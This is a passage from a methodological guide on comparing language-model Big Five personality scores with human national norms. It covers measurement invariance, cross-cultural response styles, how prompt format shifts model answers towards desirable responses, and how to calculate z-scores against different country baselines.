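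### Three levels of measurement invariance

Researchers can also test the questionnaire itself. Measurement invariance means that it relates to the trait in the same way in every group. The usual tests treat the average answer to an item, for people at a given level of the trait, as

answer = intercept + loading × trait level

The loading is how strongly the item reflects the trait. The intercept is the average answer of people at the trait's reference level, here set at zero. The tests check three increasingly strict conditions.

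- **Configural invariance** requires the same structure. The same items belong to the same traits in both countries.
- **Metric invariance** also requires the same loadings. A one-unit increase in the trait then changes each answer by the same amount in both countries, so researchers can compare how the trait relates to other things, such as income.
- **Scalar invariance** also requires the same intercepts. People with the same level of the trait then give the same average answer in both countries, which is what a comparison of means needs.

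The roller coaster item in the next example is based on a real one. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* (Allik, Realo and McCrae, 2023) mentions a NEO PI-R item about enjoying roller coasters that few Filipinos endorsed in a 2011 study by Timothy Church and colleagues. The paper attributes this to the rarity of roller coasters in the Philippines rather than to a lack of excitement seeking. Excitement seeking is a facet of extraversion, so the item lowers Filipino extraversion scores.

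In this example, which uses invented numbers, people in countries A and B answer four items, and the average level of extraversion is zero in both countries.

| Item | Loading in both countries | Intercept in A | Intercept in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks easily to strangers | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Likes to take charge | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Often feels cheerful | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Enjoys roller coasters | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
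| Mean of the four items | | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The questionnaire has the same factor structure and loadings in both countries, so it passes the configural and metric tests. More extraverted people score higher within each country. But one item lowers country B's mean by 0.3 points. If the scale's SD is 0.6, that is a false difference of half an SD, larger than many of the national differences in the published data.

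To test for scalar invariance, a researcher fits a model that forces the intercepts to be equal across countries but lets the average trait level differ. If people in B were really less extraverted, all four answers would be lower, each in proportion to its loading. Here only the roller coaster item is lower, by 1.2 points, so the model fits badly and the researcher can trace the problem to that item. Some studies then let the faulty intercepts differ and compare countries using the remaining items, which is called partial scalar invariance.

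Mõttus and colleagues point out that the scalar test can miss a bias that affects all items alike. If strict local standards lower the answers to every item by a similar amount, the result looks almost exactly like a lower trait level. The model fits well, and researchers would interpret the difference as real. Failing the test is therefore a good reason not to compare means, but passing it doesn't rule out this kind of bias. Vignettes can detect it because they compare answers with something outside the questionnaire.

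### How often questionnaires pass

*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) reviews 233 publications from about 20 years of research. The table gives the strongest result it reports for the main questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Highest level reached | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| NEO PI-R | Scalar, but only configural for openness | 23 cultures |
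| IPIP-NEO-120 | Scalar for neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness; metric for agreeableness and openness | 12 countries, all in English |
| BFI-44 | Metric, except for neuroticism | 31 countries |
| BFI-2 | Partial scalar | United States and Serbia |
| BFI-10 | No support across countries | |
| IPIP 50-item markers | No tests found | |

Sheppard and colleagues warn against comparing the average personality of different cultures, because nearly all the measures lack scalar invariance. The BFI-44 country means therefore come from a questionnaire that has not passed the test for scalar invariance across many countries. The 50-item markers, which were used to collect the million-record online file, are in a worse position because the review found no study that had tested whether they work the same way across countries.

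The results for the IPIP-NEO-120 are more encouraging, but they support comparing English-speaking volunteers on only three traits, not on agreeableness or openness. Even the scalar result for extraversion is hard to reconcile with the 22-country study by Kajonius and Mac Giolla, in which the extraversion items fell short of the usual minimum fit in every country. Invariance tests mostly check whether fit gets worse when countries have to share loadings or intercepts, so a model that describes every country poorly can still pass.

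Better sampling doesn't remove the problem. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a study of nearly representative samples from 19 countries. The study found the same structure and acceptably similar loadings in every country, but not full scalar invariance. The same problem led the OECD to remove country averages from the PIAAC data.

One team used a search algorithm to build a 15-item questionnaire from the BFI-2 that showed scalar invariance across France, Germany, Poland, Spain and the United States. Its scales had an average reliability of only .63, and the items were chosen for those five countries, so they might not show invariance in a sixth.

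### Where the five traits do not appear

In some populations, even the configural level fails. *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* compared face-to-face surveys in low- and middle-income countries with answers from 198,356 website volunteers. The researchers checked whether each of 15 BFI items was most closely related to its intended trait. All 15 items met this criterion in only 2 of the 23 survey datasets in this analysis, but in 10 of 14 countries among the website volunteers.

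The researchers also calculated how closely each dataset's loadings matched those of an American sample, where 1 is a perfect match and about .85 is the minimum for fair similarity. The average was .73 in the surveys and .90 in the online data. These results are corrected for acquiescence. Before the correction, 17 items across ten countries correlated negatively with items meant to measure the same trait; afterward, only one did.

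National culture is unlikely to be the main cause, since the online answers came from the same countries. The difference was about as large where the survey and the website used the same language, as in Colombia. The study suggests that response habits, interaction with interviewers and low education are more likely causes (the website volunteers were highly educated).

If answers don't group into the five traits as expected, a study can produce false findings about the effects of personality. For example, conscientiousness didn't significantly predict income in 10 of 14 countries. Being organised may pay less in poorer countries, but the questions may not have measured conscientiousness.

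The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon are a more extreme case. They live by hunting, fishing and growing crops, and a quarter of the adults can read. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues gave 632 of them a translation of the BFI-44. Some items were difficult to translate because the Tsimane language has no word for "art" or "enthusiasm". The five traits didn't emerge clearly from their answers, or from those of a separate sample of 430 adults who rated their spouses. The researchers instead found two broad dimensions, prosociality and industriousness.

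The five-trait structure fitted no better among Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish, which is evidence against education as the whole explanation. Translation is harder to rule out. In Burkina Faso, *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa* found that the structure of personality scores was unstable across regions and languages, and partly attributed this to the difficulty of translating a complex questionnaire into a local language. Students from Burkina Faso had one of the highest conscientiousness averages in the vignette study, but a student average reveals little about people for whom the questionnaire doesn't reliably measure the trait.

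Gurven and colleagues also point out that the BFI scales in Schmitt and colleagues' data had average reliabilities of just .48 in DR Congo and Ethiopia and .59 in Tanzania, three of the countries that scored above the United States on conscientiousness. Random answers alone can't explain these high scores, because most people score above the midpoint and random answers would pull the average down towards it. A systematic habit such as extreme answering could explain them, and so could a real difference, but scales this unreliable are poor evidence for a real difference.

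### The case for real differences

In 2002, a group of psychologists argued that researchers should treat all national differences in average scores as artefacts and assume that traits are distributed the same way in every culture. Allik, Realo and McCrae, who helped collect much of the international data, accept that response styles distort the averages but think that real differences remain.

Countries close to each other tend to have similar personality profiles, which suggests that their average scores aren't just random errors. Estonia, for example, resembles Finland more than it resembles the Philippines. But nearby countries can also share response styles. Respondents in Hong Kong, South Korea and Japan all gave few extreme ratings in the vignette study, and this shared habit could make their personality scores similar.

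Filipino samples had similar NEO PI-R profiles whether they answered in English or Filipino. This makes translation a less likely explanation for the Filipino profile, but it doesn't rule out the effects of standards and answering habits, since people could bring the same ones to both versions.

Ratings by acquaintances are better evidence, because self-flattery doesn't affect them. McCrae and Terracciano's observer ratings agreed moderately with self-reports on extraversion, neuroticism and openness, but much less on conscientiousness and hardly at all on agreeableness. The moderate agreement would be surprising if national averages were meaningless. But the observers came from the same cultures as the people who rated themselves, and used the same kind of scale. Mõttus and colleagues note that a tendency to choose extreme answers probably affects both kinds of rating.

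Outside measures avoid this problem because they don't come from personality ratings. Mõttus and colleagues (2010) took countries' average conscientiousness scores from three large datasets and compared them with 18 national characteristics, including health, religiosity, corruption and wealth. They predicted a separate relationship for each facet of conscientiousness. For example, they expected religious countries to score higher on self-discipline but lower on competence, and democratic countries to score lower on deliberation, because caution is useful under authoritarian rule. Average conscientiousness was related to most of the 18 characteristics, and the pattern matched the predictions for several facets.

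This weakens Heine and colleagues' conclusion, since a negative correlation with wealth is less puzzling if conscientiousness includes facets that are stronger in stricter societies. But the researchers concede that the correlation sizes they predicted were largely arbitrary, and that one could argue for either a positive or a negative relationship with democracy. The results also depended on whether people had rated themselves or others.

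The evidence supports some real national differences, most convincingly in extraversion and neuroticism. It doesn't establish that Japanese people are less conscientious than Americans or that Congolese people are more conscientious.

### Checks before using country norms

Someone with individual answers from two countries can run most of these tests. Published means alone allow only the first and last.

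1. Look for an invariance study of the same questionnaire in the same languages and countries. A result for the NEO PI-R says nothing about the BFI, and one for Germany and Serbia says nothing about Japan.
2. Calculate each scale's reliability in each country. If items from the same trait correlate negatively after reverse-scoring, find out why before doing anything else.
3. Check that the items group into the five traits in both countries, and compare their loadings with those of a well-studied sample. A similarity below about .85 is a warning that the scores may not measure the intended traits.
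4. Compare response styles. The share of 1s and 5s across all items gives a rough measure of extreme answering, although people with unusual personalities also choose extremes. For acquiescence, average the answers before reverse-scoring, using equal numbers of positive and negative items for each trait.
5. Test for equal loadings and then equal intercepts. If a few items fail, remove them and recalculate both means. In the roller coaster example, the other three items average 3.27 in both countries, so the false difference disappears. A model's score would have to leave out the same item.
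6. See whether the difference appears in a second dataset that used another questionnaire or another way of recruiting people. The conflicting results for Finnish conscientiousness show why one dataset isn't enough.

If the intercepts differ between countries and removing items doesn't fix this, each country's mean and SD still describe how its own respondents answered. A researcher can report where a language model's score falls relative to each country's respondents separately, but shouldn't interpret the difference between those positions as a difference between the countries' personalities. Even the separate comparisons assume the questionnaire works the same way for the model as for people.

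## Obtaining a language model score that can be set beside human scores

A language model can fill in the same questionnaire hundreds of times, in several languages, with or without its earlier answers in view, while a person usually fills it in once. Some of these choices change the model's score by more than the typical gap between two countries, so researchers have to choose a procedure before they look up a human mean. They also have to ask whether the score measures the same thing in a model as in a person, and most recent evidence suggests it doesn't.

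### Items, response scale and language

The model must be given the same items and response options as the people in the baseline, and its answers must be scored with the same key. Many items fit a language model badly, such as a statement about leaving one's belongings around, since a model has no belongings. But if an item is reworded to fit the model, the resulting score has no baseline, because no human sample has answered the reworded item.

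The model should answer in the language the human sample used, which isn't always the language of the country. The Germans in Johnson's file answered in English, so a model compared with them should too. For a comparison with the Germans in the 56-nation BFI study, it should answer the German translation, with the mistranslated item about tension scored as Schmitt and colleagues scored it. Shao and colleagues found that switching from English to Chinese raises some of a model's scores and lowers others.

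### Prompt wording

The prompt has to specify whom the answers describe. Shao and colleagues told models to answer as AI systems. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, told theirs to act as a respondent. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, added short biographies to the prompt, with details such as a peanut allergy or a job in an animal shelter, and told the models to answer to match.

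If the prompt includes a biography, the model's score partly reflects the character described. To compare a model's ordinary behaviour with people's, researchers should leave biographies out, try several neutral wordings and report how much the score varies between them.

### One item at a time or many together

People see the whole questionnaire and know it is about personality. Researchers often give a model each item in a fresh conversation instead, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested how much this matters. They gave models a 100-item IPIP questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. These are the results for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023:

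| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every score moved in the direction people regard as desirable, by an average of 1.20 human SDs. If the human mean for agreeableness were anywhere between 3.64 and 4.41, the same model would score below the average person in one format and above in the other.

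The human SDs come from *The Big Five Across Socioeconomic Status* (Hughes, Costello and colleagues, 2021), a large online study that used the Big Five Inventory. GPT-4 answered a different questionnaire, so the conversion into SDs is approximate. Using the SD of 0.60 from Nordmann's BFI-2 respondents would make the agreeableness shift 1.28 SDs instead of 1.20. The raw shift averaged 0.82 points on a five-point scale, which is large by either SD.

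Salecha and colleagues compared other models using batches of one and ten. The average shift was 1.06 human SDs for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Newer and larger models tended to shift more. All of these models are now old, so the comparison would need to be repeated for a current one.

The shift seems to depend on whether the model can identify the items as part of a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Giving GPT-4 a single item and telling it that it was completing a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as giving it five items at once. Presenting items separately therefore doesn't prevent the shift if each prompt names the questionnaire.

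Agreeing with everything can't be the whole explanation, because the shift fell to 0.54 SDs but didn't disappear when the researchers reversed all the items. The shift was about as large with paraphrased items, so it doesn't depend on having memorised the exact wording. Familiarity with the tests probably still plays a part. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that popular questionnaires, including the BFI-44, were in the training data of most of the models it tested. The study also tested whether models have learned how the questionnaires are scored and can choose answers that produce a target score.

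Giving the model the whole questionnaire at once is closer to what people did, and human averages already include people's tendency to describe themselves favourably. But giving it one item at a time provides less of a cue that it is being tested. Neither format is neutral, so a careful study would report scores from both. If the model scores above the human mean in one format and below it in the other, the comparison is inconclusive.

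### Temperature and unanswered items

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Temperature controls how often it produces something other than the most probable piece. Suppose a model gives "4" a probability of 55% and "5" a probability of 45%. At a temperature of zero it always answers 4, while at a temperature of one its answers average 4.45.

Such differences could add up over a questionnaire, but in practice they seem to matter little. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* found that temperature changed the spread of BFI scores but hardly changed their averages. Salecha and colleagues found the shift towards desirable answers at temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

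Refusals can change the score more. A model may reply that it is an AI and has no feelings, and the researcher then has to decide what to enter. Suppose it answers eight of the twelve items on a scale, with an average of 4.5 after reverse-scoring, and refuses the other four. Its score is 4.5 if the researcher leaves out the refused items and 4.0 if the researcher records each refusal as a neutral 3. With a human SD of 0.6, the two scores differ by 0.83 SDs.

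Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, recorded refusals as 3, which treats "the question doesn't apply to me" as "I am average". Shao and colleagues asked each item up to five times and left it out if the model still refused. Refusals remained more common in English than in Chinese. Meyer and colleagues restricted the output of open models to valid options, which prevents refusals but may produce an answer the model would not otherwise have given.

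Leaving items out is the most transparent choice if the researcher also removes them from the human scores and recalculates the mean and SD. That requires a human dataset with answers to individual items, such as Johnson's file.

### Why repeated runs are not a sample of people

Researchers usually give the model the questionnaire several times and report a mean and standard deviation (SD). This SD measures how much one model's answers vary by chance between identical runs, whereas the SD in a human norm measures how much people differ from one another. The closest human equivalent to the model's SD is the spread of one person's scores over many sittings.

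The personality-steering study gave the BFI to GPT-5 twenty times. Its conscientiousness scores had a mean of 4.69 and an SD of 0.16. In the human sample used for comparison, the mean was 3.55 and the SD 0.73. The gap of 1.14 points can be standardised in three ways:

- Dividing by the human SD gives 1.56, which is the model's position among people.
- Dividing by the SD over runs gives 7.1, which would be an absurdly extreme score for a person.
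- Combining the two SDs with equal weight, as the usual formula for comparing two groups does, gives about 2.2. This mixes differences between people with chance variation in one model.

Only the first is a z-score against the human baseline. Lowering the temperature can make the second almost arbitrarily large, and at a temperature of zero the SD over runs may be zero, which leaves it undefined. Significance tests that treat runs as separate people have a similar problem, because adding more runs can make even a trivial difference significant.

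Researchers can use the SD over runs to estimate how precisely they know the model's average. With twenty runs and an SD of 0.16, the standard error is 0.16 / √20, or about 0.04 points. This covers chance variation under one prompt but not the effect of changing the prompt, which was many times larger in the GPT-4 experiment.

Giving the model many biographies widens the spread of its scores, but that spread depends on which biographies the researcher chose. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on whether a model is an individual or a population. For a comparison with a human baseline, it is simpler to treat the model as one respondent and take the SD entirely from the human data.

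### The early evidence that the tests work differently

Even a carefully obtained model score may not mean the same thing as a person's score. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (Dorner et al., 2023) argued that models' answers depart systematically from typical human ones and can't be interpreted in the same way. The tests described earlier for comparing countries also apply to models, which can be treated as another group whose answers may relate differently to the trait.

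Sühr and colleagues gave the 50-item markers to three models and compared the results with the million-record online file. They scored each respondent separately on the positively worded and reversed items, then subtracted the second score from the first. The average difference was close to zero for people, 0.6 points for GPT-4 (larger than for 89% of people), and 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models often agreed with items describing them as extraverted and also with items describing them as introverted.

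A difference of 0.6 means each answer was about 0.3 points too high on the agreement scale, and a difference of 1.5 means 0.75 points. The same shift would raise a model's score on the BFI-44's unbalanced openness scale by 0.18 or 0.45 points.

The researchers then gave the BFI-2 to the same models with 100 biographies. In people, the items form five recognisable groups, but they didn't clearly do so for any of the models. Many scales still had reliabilities above .7, which would normally count as acceptable. A reliability coefficient shows that responses to the items are correlated, but not that the intended trait is the reason.

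### How much of the difference between models is answering habit

Meyer and colleagues examined this problem in 56 instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests and act as assistants. They gave each model the 300-item IPIP-NEO one item at a time, at a temperature of zero, and compared their results with those of 20,993 people.

The method relies on items worded in opposite directions. Anxious people tend to agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Before reverse-scoring, respondents' scores on the two kinds of item should correlate negatively if real differences in the trait dominate, and positively if a habit of choosing high or low numbers dominates.

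The correlations between the two kinds of item ranged from −.69 to −.82 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models. The share of variance due to the answering habit is (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation. Across all five traits, this share was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. For neuroticism, it was 9% in people and 84% in models. Five models each answered all 300 items with the same number.

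This habit can change whether a model scores above or below people. Suppose a model averages 4.6 on the positively worded agreeableness items and 2.6 on the negatively worded ones, which becomes 3.4 after reverse-scoring. Suppose also that people average 3.7 on both halves after reverse-scoring, with an SD of 0.6.

| Items used | Model's score | z against people |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 4.6 | +1.5 |
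| Negative only | 3.4 | −0.5 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 4.0 | +0.5 |

A balanced questionnaire such as the BFI-2, in which half the items are reverse-keyed, is a better choice for a model than an unbalanced one. Reporting the regular and reverse-keyed halves separately shows how strongly the model tends to agree with items regardless of their content.

The 81% to 90% range measures differences between models, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap between models and people comes from answering habits. A tendency shared by every model would not appear in it. The panel also included 46 open models, some very small. The ten commercial models, including Claude and GPT-5.4 versions, had less bias, though still more than the average person.

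Once the researchers separated out the bias, most models scored near the midpoint on every trait. Human averages on agreeableness are well above the midpoint, so many of these models would look less agreeable than people. GPT-5, however, scored 4.27 on the BFI, above the average of 3.66 in its human comparison sample. The two studies used different models, questionnaires and prompts, and a claim that language models are more agreeable than people would need to hold across all three.

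### 244 models and one main dimension

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which examined whether Big Five questionnaires describe language models, distinguish between them and reveal the same five traits in models as in people.

They first assessed the content of five questionnaires. The original items, written for people, weren't suitable enough for language models, but items adapted for models could be. This makes a human baseline hard to get, because human norms exist only for the original items.

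Zierahn and colleagues then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families (groups of related models, such as different sizes of Llama). Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. If a particular model scores as more conscientious than people, that difference may therefore be mostly one that language models share.

Small differences can still be consistent. In Shao and colleagues' study, a classifier was 81% to 83% accurate at identifying which of nine models had produced a set of answers. The models may not differ in personality, though, since stable answering habits would also make them recognisable.

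The five-trait structure didn't appear either. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of .92 or more. Two scores that correlate at .92 share about 85% of their variance, so a model's score on one of these traits nearly determines its scores on the others. If a chart shows such a model scoring high on several desirable traits, those scores amount to little more than one finding.

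Instruction tuning may explain why several traits rise and fall together across models. Compared with base models, which have learned only to continue text, models tuned to be assistants had Big Five scores that were systematically shifted towards socially desirable answers. If tuning moves some models further than others, but always towards the favourable end of several traits at once, those traits will be correlated. Halo bias has a similar effect in people, though it is only one of several influences on the human data.

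Desirable answers may still reflect how a model behaves, since developers train assistants to be patient and helpful. But a questionnaire can't show whether a model has learned to be patient or only that patience is the approved answer.

### The case for valid scores

Serapio-García and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They tested 18 models, presenting each item with 1,250 combinations of prompts. The combinations included 50 biographies and varied the instructions and response options. The researchers recorded the model's probability for each response option instead of having it generate text.

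The language model scores had to meet several standards. Items measuring the same trait had to agree with one another. Scores on the 300-item IPIP-NEO had to correlate strongly with BFI scores for the same trait and much less with BFI scores for other traits. The average difference between these correlations had to be at least .40. Scores also had to relate to 11 other psychological tests about as strongly as they do in people. Some models met these standards under specific prompts, and the evidence was stronger for larger and instruction-tuned models.

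Serapio-García and colleagues varied the prompt within each model, while Zierahn and colleagues compared different models and found that they barely differ, so the two findings are compatible. A model can portray an outgoing character and a shy one consistently across two questionnaires without having a level of extraversion of its own. The results from Serapio-García and colleagues therefore support using the tests to measure characters that models portray, but they give much weaker support for placing a model on a human scale when it hasn't been given a biography.

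Sühr and colleagues also used biographies but didn't find the five traits. They suggest that the longer IPIP-NEO may work better than the BFI-2, or that Google's PaLM models, which Serapio-García and colleagues tested, may simulate people better than the models in their own study.

Coherent answers also don't guarantee that a model's scores predict its behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave the BFI-44 to 11 models with personas and found average reliabilities between .79 and .86, in line with human values. But the scores correlated at only about .06 to .07 with the models' behaviour in tasks. Serapio-García and colleagues did find that prompts designed to change a model's personality scores also changed the social media posts it wrote. The same kind of instruction shaped both, so the result shows that models follow personality instructions across tasks, but it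 is weaker evidence of what an ordinary model's score predicts.

Evidence that scores are repeatable has similar limits. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), an earlier position paper, cites work by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues in which repeated Big Five tests gave similar scores over time. But it cautions that this literature lacks the test-retest coefficients needed for a firm conclusion, and that a study by Bojana Bodroža and colleagues found only limited stability. It also cites Huang and colleagues among those who found that scores change with the prompt.

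Both results can be true, since a model can answer one prompt the same way every week but answer differently when the prompt changes. A useful score must be repeatable, but the five models that each gave a single number to every item would also pass a repeatability test.

If the Big Five don't describe models, other dimensions might. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a 240-item questionnaire for models and found five factors, including verbosity, that don't match the Big Five. The five factors reappeared when the researchers split the data in half, though the verbosity factor weakened considerably without OpenAI's four models. Such a questionnaire may eventually describe models better, but its scores can't be compared with human scores until people have answered it too.

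### What the comparison can still claim

A model's z-score is arithmetically correct even if the model has no personality in the human sense. GPT-5 averaged 4.27 on the BFI's agreeableness items across runs that used the same procedure. The human sample averaged 3.66 with an SD of 0.72, so GPT-5's average was 0.85 SDs higher. If the human scores followed a normal curve, GPT-5's average would be at about the 80th percentile.

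That result shows that GPT-5 described itself in more agreeable terms than about 80% of this sample. Saying that GPT-5 is more agreeable than 80% of people would also assume that the sample represents people in general and that the questionnaire measures the same trait in GPT-5 as in people.

The narrower statement is still useful for comparing versions of a model. If a developer gives each new version the same questionnaire with the same prompts, a change of half a human SD is a sign that the model's self-description has changed noticeably. Using the human scale expresses the size of that change in familiar units. To learn whether the new version also treats its users differently, the developer would have to examine its replies to them, and a comparison with people would require human replies to the same messages.

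## Calculating a model's position against one country and against many

Switching from one country's baseline to another's can move a model's z-score by more than one SD, and sometimes change its sign, even though the model's answers stay the same. The calculation is short. Most of the work is choosing a baseline that fits the claim and checking how much the result depends on that choice.

The examples below use an invented model and real country values from the 56-nation BFI study by Schmitt and colleagues. The model's score stays the same throughout so that only the baseline changes, though a real comparison with Japan would use the model's answers in Japanese. The z-scores show where the model falls among each country's respondents and don't measure personality differences between countries.

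### From a raw score to a new baseline

Suppose a hypothetical model answers the BFI-44 many times and averages 4.10 on conscientiousness and 3.88 on openness. Suppose also that the American reference sample averages 3.45 on conscientiousness (SD 0.65) and 3.70 on openness (SD 0.60). These American figures are hypothetical too, because the published country table contains only T-scores. Against the United States, the model's position is:

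- Conscientiousness: z = (4.10 − 3.45) / 0.65 = +1.00, so T = 60.
- Openness: z = (3.88 − 3.70) / 0.60 = +0.30, so T = 53.

One formula changes the baseline:

new z = (score − new mean) / new SD

The score, mean and SD must be in the same units. T-scores work just as well as raw scores, because converting to T only shifts and stretches the scale. The BFI table lists every country's mean and SD in American T-score units, so the model's 60 and 53 can go directly into the formula.

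### Conscientiousness: the same direction but a different size

| Compared with | Mean | SD | Model's z at T = 60 | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.00 | 10.00 | +1.00 | 84 |
| Japan | 37.82 | 9.30 | +2.38 | 99 |
| DR Congo | 55.71 | 9.28 | +0.46 | 68 |

For Japan, the calculation is (60 − 37.82) / 9.30 = 2.38. The model scores above average in all three countries, but about a third of Congolese respondents would outscore it, compared with almost no Japanese respondents.

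Verbal labels can hide or exaggerate such differences. The IPIP suggests calling scores within half an SD of the mean "average" and those outside it "low" or "high". If scores follow a normal curve, about 38% of people are average and 31% fall in each of the other groups. The model is then high in conscientiousness by American and Japanese standards and average by Congolese ones. But its z of 0.46 against the Congolese mean is close enough to the boundary that a slightly different sample could have changed the label. The IPIP warns against sorting people into categories, and reporting the z avoids the problem.

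A common shortcut is to subtract the other country's mean but keep the American SD. For Japanese conscientiousness the error is small, with a z of 2.22 instead of 2.38. The error is larger for South Korean extraversion, which has a mean of 44.86 and an SD of only 6.71. A model at T = 60 would have a z of 1.51 (93rd percentile) with the American SD and 2.26 (99th percentile) with the Korean SD.

### Openness: the direction changes

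| Compared with | Mean | SD | Model's z at T = 53 | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.00 | 10.00 | +0.30 | 62 |
| Chile | 54.69 | 9.20 | −0.18 | 43 |
| Japan | 41.53 | 10.46 | +1.10 | 86 |

The same answers now make the model more open than the average American and less open than the average Chilean. It is at the 62nd percentile in the United States and the 43rd in Chile, which is ordinary in both countries, so the change of sign matters less than it seems. The difference from the Japanese average is more substantial, since a z of 1.10 would count as high by most conventions.

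A researcher who can choose among 56 countries as the baseline could support almost any claim about this model's openness. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the baseline before calculating the result and explaining their choice.

### What the percentiles assume

The percentiles in both tables assume that each country's scores follow a normal curve. This assumption matters most far from the mean. A z of 2.38 implies that about 0.9% of Japanese respondents would outscore the model, or roughly two of the 259 people in the sample. A sample this size can't confirm such a small percentage, so the most precise claim the data support is that the model scores higher than nearly all the Japanese respondents.

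Skewed scores cause a larger problem. De Beurs and Cloutier (2024), in *Test MultiDimensionnel de Personnalité (TMDP)*, examined a French-language questionnaire about psychiatric problems, using answers from 356 members of the general population and 1,800 patients. Most people in the general population reported few symptoms, so their scores bunched at the low end. T-scores from the usual formula generally differed by about five points, or half an SD, from T-scores that allowed for the skew, and were too high at the upper end of the scale. Big Five scores are usually less skewed than symptom counts, so the error for a model should be smaller, but agreeableness in particular can be noticeably skewed.

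Researchers who have individual answers can avoid the assumption by counting. De Beurs and Cloutier define the percentile rank as the share of people who scored lower plus half the share who scored the same. If 130 of 200 people scored below the model and 20 matched it, the model's percentile rank is (130 + 10) / 200 = 70%. This calculation also needs a named reference group. In De Beurs and Cloutier's example, a patient's pessimism score is higher than that of 93% of the general population but only 49% of other patients.

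### Error in the mean and the range of individuals

A baseline's standard error is its SD divided by the square root of the sample size, and it describes how precisely the sample estimates its population's mean. Readers can easily confuse it with the SD, and this can make an ordinary score look remarkable.

For openness in Chile, the standard error is 9.20 / √312 = 0.52 T-points, so the 95% interval for the Chilean mean runs from about 53.7 to 55.7. If scores are normally distributed, the middle 95% of individual Chileans score between about 37 and 73. The model's score of 53 is just below the interval for the mean but near the centre of the range for individuals, and 43% of Chileans would score lower. A researcher could correctly report that the model scored significantly below the Chilean average, but readers might take this to mean that the model is unusually low in openness.

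Larger samples make this misunderstanding more likely. With 25,000 people and an SD of 10, the standard error is only 0.06 points. A model that scored 0.2 points from the mean would differ significantly from it, although the model would be at the 49th or 51st percentile.

The standard error also covers only chance variation in who took part. In this example, a bigger risk is error in the raw American mean, which a researcher would have to take from another study. An error in the mean of the sample that defined T = 50 would shift the model and Chile equally and cancel out, but an error in the mean of a different American sample would shift only the model. If the openness mean from the other study were 0.2 SDs too low, the model's T-score would be 55 instead of 53, and its z against Chile would change from −0.18 to +0.03. The safest solution is to get the Chilean raw mean and SD and compare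 the model with them directly.

### When the choice of country matters

Eta squared, the share of variance associated with country, shows roughly how far a change of country can move a result. The total variance among people from many countries is the variance between the country means plus the variance within countries. If the total SD is 1, the variance between country means equals eta squared, so:

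spread of country means = √(eta squared)

At 1.8%, the average Kajonius and Mac Giolla found for facets, the spread is √0.018 = 0.13 SDs. At 9%, the BFI figure for agreeableness and conscientiousness, the spread is 0.30 SDs. Based on the BFI figures for the other traits, it is 0.26 for openness, 0.22 for neuroticism and 0.17 for extraversion.

Suppose a model scores above the average country and country means follow a normal curve. The next table shows the percentage of countries whose mean would be higher than the model's score. Using one of those countries as the baseline would reverse the finding.

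| Model's distance above the average country | Countries that reverse the finding at 1.8% | Countries that reverse the finding at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SDs | 23% | 37% |
| 0.3 SDs | 1% | 16% |
| 0.6 SDs | Under 0.1% | 2% |
| 1.0 SDs | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If the model's distance from the average country is at least twice the spread of the country means, the direction of the finding should hold in about 98% of countries. That threshold is 0.27 SDs if differences between countries account for 1.8% of the variance in scores, and 0.60 SDs if they account for 9%. Below the threshold, a claim about how the model compares with "people" should name the country or give results for several.

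The BFI data allow a check on this rule. The 56 countries' mean openness scores average 49.3, with an SD of 2.8 points. A model at 53 is 1.3 SDs above that average, so about five countries should have higher means, and five do: Chile, Belgium, Bangladesh, Estonia and Romania. For conscientiousness, the country means average 46.9, with an SD of 3.3 points. A model at 60 is about four SDs above that average, and no country's mean is that high.

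Which value of eta squared to use depends on where the baseline comes from. A researcher using BFI country means should use the BFI figure for that trait, whether or not the differences between countries are real, because a misleading country mean changes the model's z as much as an accurate one does. For NEO PI-R facets, the threshold is about 0.7 SDs, based on the 3.48-point spread that Allik and colleagues found.

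The rule applies only to the direction of a finding. The size of the gap can still change a great deal, as the Japanese and Congolese results for conscientiousness show. The rule also does not cover a change of dataset or questionnaire, which can move a mean further than most changes of country do, as happened with British conscientiousness.

### Four baselines for four questions

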